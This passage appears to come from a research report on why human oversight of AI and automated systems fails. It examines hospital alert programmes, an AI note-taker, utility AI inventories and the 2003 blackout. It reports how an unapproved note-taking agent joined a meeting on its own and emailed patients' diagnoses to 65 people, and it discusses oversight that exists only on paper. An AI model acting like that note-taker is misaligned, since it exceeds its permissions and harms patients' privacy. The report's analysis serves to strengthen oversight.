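Because so much of the record is missing, one more failure in an overloaded team is only weak evidence that overload makes failure more likely. Suppose 70% of all teams are overloaded. If overload makes no difference, about 70% of failures will involve an overloaded team. If the claim is true, the share might be 90%. A failure is then 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3 times as likely to involve an overloaded team if the claim is true as if it is false. But a failure is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 times as likely to involve a team with time to spare if the claim is false as if it is true. It would therefore take more than four failures in overloaded teams to outweigh one in a team with time to spare.

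How much a reported failure proves about a weakness depends on how common that weakness is. If only 10% of teams were overloaded but 30% of failures involved an overloaded team, each confirming case would shift the odds by a factor of three and each contrary case by only 1.3. Researchers should therefore find out how common a weakness is among ordinary institutions before they collect more examples of it. Overloaded staff and unclear roles seem more likely to be common than rare.

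The Hugging Face break-in contradicts the time claim. The warning reached OpenAI's on-call staff 11 days before the main attack, so oversight failed even though the route was fast enough. The case probably contradicts the authority claim as well, since the staff seem to have been free to stop the evaluation and chose not to. Somebody answered the alert but decided to carry on, so whether the case supports the warning claim depends on whether an inadequate answer counts as no answer. A coder should decide this before reading the case.

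Matched comparisons are better still, because they can hold the design constant. Suppose two hospitals run the same scheduling agent with the same permissions, and a faulty update makes both copies cancel the wrong appointments. The first hospital lets its clerks pause the agent, while the second makes them ask a manager first and loses far more appointments. The software was identical, so its design cannot explain the difference. Better staffing at the first hospital still could, so a good match also compares the hospitals' other features. Patriot and Aegis, two American air-defence systems with differently trained crews, give military researchers a partial match of this kind.

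AI agents should make such matches easier to find. When a supplier updates the same agent in 40 hospitals on one night, it creates a natural experiment, provided that somebody records how long each hospital took to notice a fault and stop the agent. The comparison would need the hospitals that stopped the agent quickly as much as those that did not, but ordinary incident databases would leave out most of the quick ones.

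### Oversight on paper

A case contradicts a claim only if the organisation really had the protective feature the claim describes. Suppose a hospital reports that "a human reviewed every action" and the agent still did harm. If the reviewer had nine seconds per action, the case is not evidence against the workload claim.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person is formally in charge of reviewing an AI system but cannot, in practice, judge it independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Managers can create this problem unintentionally, because reviewers under pressure gradually come to confirm the system's output instead of judging it, and the record looks the same in both cases.

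Kasneci and Kasneci want institutions to replace the statement that a human is "in the loop" with tests of reviewing power. An institution would set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and give reviewers the original evidence. It would also make its routes for overriding the system and escalating concerns measurable, name someone with end-to-end responsibility, and set the level of failure at which it will halt or roll back the system. Several of these measures correspond closely to the six claims. Review time bears on the workload claim, the named person on the owner claim, and the override and escalation routes on the authority and time claims. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend protecting reviewers who object and reporting near misses, which bears on the warning claim.

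To find out whether the review is real, they propose measuring the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override or escalate safety-critical recommendations. Override rates are hard to interpret alone. If reviewers correct 1% of an agent's actions, they could be catching every error, if 1% of the actions are wrong, or missing four in five, if 5% are wrong, and planted errors can show which is the case.

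The paper is a perspective that draws on other people's research, and Kasneci and Kasneci describe their indicators as illustrative rather than validated. Nobody has yet shown that institutions with good scores have fewer accidents. The indicators are still useful to an investigator, who can ask for review times and override rates after a failure if the logs survive, even if managers had never looked at these figures. But a hospital can supply the detection rate only if it was already testing its overseers before the agent did any harm.

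## What do AI failures and successes in hospitals show?

The record of a case from Ontario, Canada, describes the organisation involved more fully than the AI developers' disclosures do. The main source is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner to an unnamed hospital. The letter relies on the hospital's own account of events.

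### A departed doctor's note-taker

A doctor left the hospital in June 2023. Against hospital policy, he had used his personal email address for a group that met online to discuss liver patients. The organiser did not remove him from the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The hospital had not approved this AI tool, which transcribes and summarises meetings.

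On 23 September the tool found the link in the doctor's calendar, joined the meeting without him and recorded it without notice. The doctors present discussed seven patients. Afterwards the tool emailed 65 people a summary and access to the transcript, which included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital learned about the recording from this email.

The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told the recipients to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. Some of them may have left after the meeting, but the doctor was probably not the only former colleague still on the list. The hospital also told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office concluded that the hospital was responsible for the patients' information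 and should have made the request itself. On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital wrote to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, describes the tool as an AI agent that attended the meeting when the doctor did not. The tool joined, recorded and sent out the results without anyone's approval on the day, but it is a simple agent that probably follows much the same steps every time.

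The case supports the claim about owners. Nobody at the hospital was responsible for the tool, and for 15 months nobody revoked the access it eventually used. However, the weakness existed before the agent did, since the same invitation would have let the doctor listen in himself. A register of approved agents, each with a named owner, would not have included this tool, so the hospital needed someone to be responsible for the meeting's guest list.

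The design explanation fits equally well. The commissioner's office recommended a "lobby" for every online meeting about patients, so that the host has to admit each participant. An attentive host could then have kept the tool out even with an outdated guest list. The hospital's own fix, a firewall that blocks AI note-takers for people on site, would probably not have stopped a tool that a former employee ran from outside, and new privacy training would not have reached him. A more useful change was a rule that staff check the participant list and remove unapproved AI tools before they discuss patients.

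The letter contains nothing on the other five claims. It does not mention how busy the doctors were, whether anyone noticed an odd participant, or whether anyone had complained about note-takers before. The 85 days came after the damage, so they don't support the claim about time.

### Who should receive an alert?

The Ontario hospital had nobody watching the tool. Older software that warns staff when a patient is getting worse provides evidence on how to organise people who do watch. These predictive models are not agents, but staff must judge each alert, much as they would an agent's request for approval. Some hospitals also documented who received the alerts and what happened to the patients.

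In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays in their hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

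The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The study did not examine how staff responded to the model.

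Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider that owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, organised its response in more detail. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates every hour how likely a ward patient is to die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe what happens when the 12-hour risk reaches 8%:

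1. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the patient's chart. Ward staff do not see the alert.
2. The remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.
3. The doctor decides whether to start a rescue plan, call in palliative care, or do both.
4. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff carry out the agreed steps.

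The rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients competing for their attention. The number of alerts was also manageable, at about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A hospital with 280 patients would get eight a day. If each chart review took 15 minutes, that would be two hours of work a day, and a remote team could do it for many hospitals.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare hospitals that had started with those still waiting. They also included patients from the year before the first launch. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the programme was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the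 programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, so there was no sign that the extra attention came at their expense.

This is a large effect in a large study, but its cause is not clear. Kaiser did not randomise the order in which most hospitals introduced the alerts. The researchers found no clinically significant changes in vital-sign measurements, treatments or care instructions that could explain the fall in deaths, and they could not establish exactly when clinicians acted after an alert. They accept that a broad change in hospital culture might be responsible. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits workflow and collaboration between doctors, nurses and other staff, as well as the electronic tools. This is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effects of these factors.

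Other alert systems have had less success. Escobar and colleagues cite a study in which an automated version of a standard warning score had no effect on deaths or intensive care admissions. Too many alerts frustrated staff, and nurses on the wards largely ignored the score. The nurses may have been overloaded, as the workload claim predicts, or they may have learned that most alerts were wrong. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of devices that monitor ward patients, found 12 studies that measured deaths. Five reported better survival and seven found no significant change.

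### How much of the difference is the model?

Kaiser's model did better than Epic's first one on every figure, although the comparison is rough because the two models predict different things. Kaiser's nurses may therefore deserve less credit than they seem to. The model had an area under the curve of 0.82 and caught 49% of the patients who deteriorated, while only 8% of stays reached the threshold.

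Even a well-organised hospital could have gained little from Epic's sepsis model as the Michigan researchers tested it. Staff would have had no alert to act on for the patients it missed, and most of the patients with sepsis it did flag had already received antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) were flagged and had not been treated in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

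Those numbers depend on the alert threshold, though, and the right threshold depends on who receives the alerts. In a reply quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic argued that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. By the same logic, a hospital with dedicated reviewers can use a lower threshold and will catch more patients with the same model. At Kaiser's threshold, about 11 in 12 flagged patients will not deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Busy ward nurses might soon stop looking at such alerts, but a nurse whose job is to screen them can keep checking.

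A model's accuracy also varies with the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model gave areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objected to its use of billing codes to define sepsis. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own patients and make someone responsible for doing so.

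Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new one flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Even so, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The researchers recommend team huddles or screening by bedside nurses to sort true alarms from false ones.

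This upgrade was close to an experiment that could separate the model's effect from the organisation's. All four health systems had been using the old version, and staff handled alerts the same way after the new model began triggering them. If deaths had fallen, the better model would have been the likely reason. But the study was not designed to measure the effect on deaths.

In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, three years after its replacement came out. Some may have nobody responsible for retiring it. Others may have tested it and found that it works for their patients. The number alone doesn't show which is more common.

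Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch also used dedicated nurses, who watched a dashboard of patients at risk and phoned the doctors. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the published accuracy of Sepsis Watch is generally higher than that of Epic's second version. Duke, like Kaiser, combined a good model with a well-organised response, so its apparent success does not show which of them mattered more.

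A randomised trial gives better evidence that a model can help. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers tested a warning system based on nurses' own notes in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In the units that used it, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. The trial did not test whether it matters who receives the warnings.

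Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of how a warning reaches the emergency team. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, studied a Saudi hospital where ward nurses recorded vital signs by hand, worked out a warning score and called the team. After the hospital installed a wireless network that sent the signs and scores straight to the team, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, report a similar change on two British wards. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%).

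Both systems removed the step that failed in the MERIT trial, where staff had a faster route but often didn't use it. The evidence supports the time claim only weakly, because each study compared a hospital with its own past and automation also removed errors in measuring and adding up. It supports the design explanation just as much, because the hospitals shortened the route by installing equipment.

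A stronger test would vary the model and the organisation separately. Some hospitals would use an older model and others a newer one. Within each group, a random half would send alerts to ward nurses and the other half would send them to a remote team. If the remote team reduced deaths with both models, the benefit could be attributed to the organisation and not only to the model.

Hospitals can't copy Kaiser's arrangement for every AI agent. Kaiser's alerts come up to 12 hours ahead and need no immediate response, which leaves time for a chart review, a bedside assessment and a call to the doctor, but an agent can cancel a scan in a second. The same chain of people would suit an agent that waits for approval before making a change, but it would be far too slow for one that acts first.

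### Hospital agents in 2026

Many hospitals now have agents to oversee. *Health care's emerging risk*, an Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. According to the survey, 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Most of the officials (72%) said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department.

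Imprivata sells security products, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved agents. The 72% is a share of officials, not of agents, and it includes ordinary AI tools, so one nurse using a chatbot might be enough for an official to answer "yes". Still, the Ontario case shows how much one unapproved tool can do, and a hospital cannot assign an overseer to an agent it doesn't know about. Sean Kelly, a doctor and Imprivata executive, suggests giving an agent credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. A rule like this might have helped in Ontario, where an invitation remained valid for more than a year after the doctor left.

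Approved systems don't necessarily have continuing oversight either. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" is too strong, because researchers who write up a launch may leave out what happens afterwards, and 12 studies are a small sample. Continuing oversight is possible, as at Kaiser, where remote nurses screen alerts and follow patients as part of the programme's routine.

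Even hospitals that want to monitor their AI have little evidence on how to do it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for research on which measurements should trigger action and how to measure harms such as alert fatigue and loss of skill. Regulatory approval doesn't provide the missing evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025 and found only three with a study that measured results such as deaths or readmissions.

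Staff often do not know who is accountable for these systems. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left accountability to their institutions but described limited support when they were unsure about an AI system's output or thought it was wrong. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* did not know whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would be responsible if AI-influenced advice harmed a patient.

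Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction is useful because the owner claim is about institutional governance. Even when it is clear who is legally liable for a mistake, a night-shift nurse could still have nobody to call. The interviews show that staff are uncertain, but they don't show that hospitals with clearer ownership have fewer failures.

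In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report based partly on focus groups with nurses. It opens with a nurse called Susan, who has to work a shift she had asked not to work. She has spent all week looking for someone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story can't count as a case for or against the authority claim, but it is a good example of what to look for. A hospital could ask its night staff who can override the scheduling system, then phone that person and see whether they can do it.

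Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, recommends matching oversight to clinical risk, so that administrative tasks might need only a check afterwards. The Ontario case is a reason for caution about this approach, because taking notes is an administrative task and no later check could take back an email containing seven patients' diagnoses.

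The risk grows as AI note-takers gain access to more of a hospital's systems. Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes* describes tools that connect to patients' electronic records and draft referrals and prescriptions as well as notes. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia issued non-binding guidance on such tools in January 2026.

There is little public evidence of AI agents causing harm inside hospitals. Bettelheim's article warns that agents with broad access could change passwords or doctors' orders, but the two real incidents it describes are the Ontario meeting and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. In neither did an agent change a hospital's records, orders or appointments. This does not mean such incidents are rare, because a wrong booking may look like a clerical error, a hospital has reasons not to disclose it, and ECRI's reporting network has accepted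 reports of AI errors only since August 2026.

### How the hospital cases score

The Kaiser programme is the hardest to code. Its staffing matched the recommendation in the workload claim, and fewer patients died. But Escobar and colleagues do not report how long alerts waited or whether the remote nurses ever fell behind, and they could not separate the nurses' contribution from the model's. Under the strict rules, the programme therefore counts as evidence neither for nor against the workload claim, although it shows that people can screen a large number of mostly false alarms when this is their job.

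| | Ontario note-taker | Epic's first sepsis model | Kaiser and Duke | Automatic relay in Saudi Arabia and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner claim | Supports | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Time claim | Silent | Silent | Silent | Supports, weakly |
| Workload, practice, authority and warning claims | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Design explanation | Fits equally well | Fits better | Cannot be separated from staffing | Fits equally well |

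## What do failures of automation and AI in power and water utilities show?

Some of the software in a power or water utility moves physical equipment, whereas a hospital agent that cancels the wrong scan changes a record. Computers that monitor or control physical processes, such as the flow of water through a dam, are called operational technology. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* explains where AI fits into these systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published it with seven other agencies in December 2025.

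The agencies use a standard model with levels 0 to 5. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and the controllers that adjust them are at level 1. Staff supervise a single process at level 2 and a whole site at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot early signs that a pump is failing. Language models and agents typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the levels below.

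A model that adjusts a controller could open a breaker or add too much chlorine to drinking water before staff notice, whereas a utility can correct wrong bills sent by a billing agent. Most models near the equipment only give advice, which usually leaves staff time to check it, though some controllers run small models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. In the agencies' invented example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the main risk is that staff replace parts too early. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems.

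Mistakes in the business systems can still have physical effects. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities already use AI to help manage the trees and bushes near power lines. If an agent that schedules this work postpones a trimming job to save money, a tree may grow into the line, even though the agent never operated a switch. Overgrown trees played a large part in the blackout of August 2003, the best-documented test of the six claims in a utility.

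### Nearly two hours without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

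The blackout began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the neighbouring network, and a regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to watch for problems at FirstEnergy and dozens of other networks. The times in the table come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*. A line "trips" when it shuts off automatically.

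| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's computer model of the grid starts to give bad results |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:32 | AEP phones FirstEnergy about a line that tripped briefly at 14:27 |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, and the system pages its IT staff |
| 15:05 | The first major line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed the problem |
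| 15:19 | AEP phones again about the 14:27 trip |
| 15:32 | The second major line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:41 | The third major line touches a tree and trips for good |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells IT staff that the screens are not updating |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips from overload, and the blackout spreads |

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and at 14:41 the main server failed, apparently as a result. The backup server took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The company had no alarm to tell operators that the alarm system had failed, so they took the silence to mean that all was well. The control room's paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines.

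The computers paged IT staff three times between 14:20 and 14:54. The staff worked on the servers without telling the control room. The alarms were still frozen after the restart, but the staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

People outside FirstEnergy's control room saw more of the problem than its operators did. When AEP first phoned about the brief trip, the operators had no record of it and did not investigate. When AEP phoned again to say that its equipment had confirmed the trip, the operator answered that without an alarm there was no sign of a problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own data as a "fluke". From 15:35, power plants, other FirstEnergy offices and MISO also called the control room. At 15:42, an operator at the Perry nuclear plant warned, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." A nearby tree-trimming crew had seen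 one of the contacts but reported the wrong line. At 15:56, the control room operators still thought that the main problem was on AEP's network.

MISO could not see the danger either. An analyst had turned off the automatic runs of its grid model while fixing the 12:15 fault, then forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the model failed again because it still listed a southern Ohio line as in service after the line had tripped at 14:02. A MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service, and nobody checked with the neighbouring coordinator until about 15:30. The model was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the blackout spread.

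By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 22% of the area's total. FirstEnergy didn't try this, though it may already have been too late to work.

### Coding the blackout

FirstEnergy's alarm system was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, planned nothing and opened no switches. The operators used it to oversee the grid, whereas an AI agent's overseers would oversee the software itself. The codes therefore treat the failing grid as what the operators had to oversee, and they apply to AI agents only by analogy.

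| | Code | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workload claim | Silent | No figures on staffing or on work waiting for operators |
| Practice claim | Supports | Operators had little practice in emergencies |
| Owner claim | Silent | No statement on who answered for the alarm software |
| Authority claim | Contradicts, weakly | Operators could cut off demand without permission, and did not |
| Time claim | Mixed | One warning came too late, and another came in time but failed |
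| Warning claim | Supports, weakly | The alarms had failed before |
| Design explanation | Fits equally well | Several technical changes would probably have prevented the blackout with the same staff |

FirstEnergy's operators learned on the job, without simulator training, and the company had never had a major disturbance for them to learn from. Most of the control system was still collecting accurate data, so they could have checked the lines by hand if they had suspected the alarms were down. The task force thought the most important reason for the delay was that operators rarely shared clues with one another. It gave infrequent emergency training as one cause, along with separate handwritten logs, poor briefings at shift changes and the seating of one operator across the hall from the others. This supports the practice claim, but training was only part of the problem.

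The two routes into the control room gave opposite results for the time claim. Both servers were down by 14:54, and the IT staff should have known that this would stop the alarms. If they had phoned the control room then, the operators would have had 11 minutes before the first major line tripped and more than an hour before the blackout spread, but the two groups first discussed the alarms at 15:42. AEP's first call, by contrast, came 33 minutes before that line tripped and changed nothing. The operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, more than the caller, a response close to automation bias, so a faster route would not have helped in that case.

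The authority claim is weak because industry rules gave FirstEnergy's operators both the right and the duty to cut off customers in an emergency. For most of the afternoon they didn't know there was an emergency, so this authority was hardly tested. They still did not use it after 15:45, when a supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. Their authority was also limited in practice, because FirstEnergy could cut off few customers by remote control and had to send people out to disconnect the rest. MISO, however, did lack full authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the agreement that would have granted it. The task force thought that MISO should have issued orders anyway, but MISO had not seen the problem and so could hardly have ordered a remedy.

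Earlier warnings only modestly support the last claim. One FirstEnergy employee told investigators that failed alarms were not unusual. However, the company had already decided to replace the system, and its IT staff had never seen this particular fault. Notes from inspection flights in 2001 and 2002 also recorded many trees that needed cutting, but the notes from spring 2003 recorded fewer, probably because it is hard to judge from the air how close a tree is to a wire.

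Supporters of the design explanation have a strong case. An automatic warning that the alarm system had failed would have alerted the operators, and equipment that automatically cut demand when the voltage fell could have acted without them. A wall map showing which lines were working might also have helped. Perrow would add that the grid was tightly coupled, since the failure spread within minutes once the fourth line tripped. But a phone call from the IT staff might have been enough, even with the same equipment.

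The task force blamed deficient company policies and practices more than the electrical conditions. It reached this conclusion partly because it defined causes in terms of the organisations whose duty was to prepare for failures.

FirstEnergy's lack of a wall map is more informative than its tree-clearing schedule because it was less common. Many other grid control rooms had such a map. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry, and many utilities with the same practice had no blackout that day. However, one blackout is a very small sample.

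An institution with AI agents could easily repeat the mistake of taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong. If an overseer's screen shows no requests for approval, the agent may be behaving well or the request system may have stalled. A utility could have software send a harmless test request every ten minutes and sound a separate alarm if one fails to arrive. This costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on anyone noticing that requests have stopped.

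### Where are the AI incidents?

Recent reports of AI harming utilities are mostly about attackers. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a wave of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), published two months later, covers research into what AI can now do against these systems. The danger is serious, but the AI belongs to the attacker and nobody at the utility is responsible for overseeing it, so such attacks are not evidence on the six claims. An attacker who took over the utility's own agent would be a different case, because its overseers might notice it behaving oddly.

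It is much harder to find well-documented cases from 2025 or 2026 in which a utility's own AI contributed to a power cut, a gas leak or unsafe water. There are at least three possible reasons.

Utilities may not be giving AI much to do. If agents mostly work in business systems and models near the equipment mostly give advice, there are few chances for a dramatic failure. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use.

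The records may also be poor. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's opinion, so it gives no reliable figure. If it is even roughly right, a bad forecast that left too few crews on duty in a storm would probably be recorded as the planner's mistake. The investigators of the 2003 blackout had phone recordings and equipment data accurate to the second. If an AI agent had cancelled a line's inspection and left no usable log, they could have established when the line failed but perhaps not why the agent cancelled the inspection.

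The third possibility is that utilities are overseeing their AI well. Engineers in this industry are used to testing equipment before they trust it, and some may be catching errors early. A utility that catches errors early has little reason to announce it.

The absence of reported failures sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. Suppose utilities have run agents for a combined 200 years without a reported serious failure. If every serious failure became public, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% a year, at the 95% confidence level. If only a quarter became public, it could be as high as about 6%. Nobody knows the total years of use or the share of failures that becomes public, so the actual limit can't be calculated yet.

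Better records could show which explanation is right. If deployment is limited, a full list of AI systems would include few that can act without approval. If records are poor, the list would include many such systems, but few would have usable logs. If oversight is good, the logs would show harmful actions that staff stopped in time.

### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission was worried about invented answers, configuration errors and cyberattacks, among other risks to safety and reliability.

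The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must report twice a year and calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the country. Repeated reports matter because a single report would miss any agent installed later.

The known uses are fairly modest. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions inspections, predictions of power cuts and customer service. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it also uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of trees and other plants near its lines. Such tools might have helped in 2003, when flights over FirstEnergy's lines failed to show how close the trees were. These examples are consistent with deployment still being limited,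 but utilities are more likely to tell journalists about uses like these than about an agent with too much access.

The order's sixty days ended on 16 November 2026. As of early December, the press does not seem to have covered the utilities' filings, so it is too soon to say what the inventory shows.

The commission defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. This definition includes systems that a utility might prefer to call ordinary software. It could also lead the commission to list a demand forecast and an agent that sends out repair crews without distinguishing between them. To test the six claims, the commission would need to know whether each system can act without approval, who is responsible for it, who may stop it and how often staff have stopped it. If it collected this information twice a year along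 with a count of failures, it could compare utilities that have a protective feature with those that don't. New York has a limited number of utilities and serious failures are rare, so the comparison would probably need the same information from other states.

### What the nine agencies assume

The December 2025 guidance gives utilities more detailed advice than New York's order does, but it is voluntary. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise utilities to teach staff how AI works and how to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or the sound of a machine. Staff should also learn what to do when the output is wrong, and stay able to run the equipment without AI.

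The agencies ask for clear written procedures for normal operation, interventions and incidents, so that people know their roles. They want people to take part in critical decisions and advise utilities to limit how far AI can control equipment without a human involved. Where a model changes control settings, the utility should build in points where a person must step in. Every AI process should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies also want logs that show which actions came from AI, which would help with the problem Wilden's expert described.

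The agencies' advice relies most on the practice claim. They assume that manual skills fade with disuse and that training can preserve them, but they don't test either assumption, and they mainly cite standards, definitions and other guidance. They also assume part of the workload claim when they warn that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Their warning about AI in direct control, that problems can escalate before operators notice, is close to the time claim. They ask for clear responsibilities but not for one named owner, and they don't say that the person watching is allowed to stop the system without asking first, which is also missing from the May 2026 guidance on agents. They give the warning claim the least attention, although they want suppliers to tell utilities about signs that an AI system can give bad advice or act wrongly.

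The agencies' advice may be good even though it is untested. FirstEnergy's experience supports the training and the procedures, and the agencies had help from companies that run or supply such systems. The recommended manual fallback, however, would be harder to carry out in a control room than it looks on paper. At times during the 2003 failure, a screen that normally updated in one to three seconds took as long as 59. Checking 40 screens would take two minutes at three seconds each, but 39 minutes at 59 seconds each. Operators who had practised only with fast screens would have been poorly prepared for this.

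Utilities with training simulators could test the agencies' main assumption by giving randomly chosen control-room crews regular practice without AI or alarms. Every crew would later face a simulated fault in which the alarms froze without notice and a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that seemed to be working. The utilities would record how long each crew took to notice that the alarms had frozen and whether it stabilised the grid in time.

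## What do failures of automated and AI systems in defence show?

The US Army and Navy have trained crews differently for similar automation, though not as an experiment. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both detect an aircraft or missile, classify it as hostile and fire at it without waiting for a person. Both systems follow rules that engineers wrote, so they aren't AI agents. But their crews have much the same job as people who oversee an agent, which is to catch a fast system's mistakes in time.

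### Two friendly aircraft

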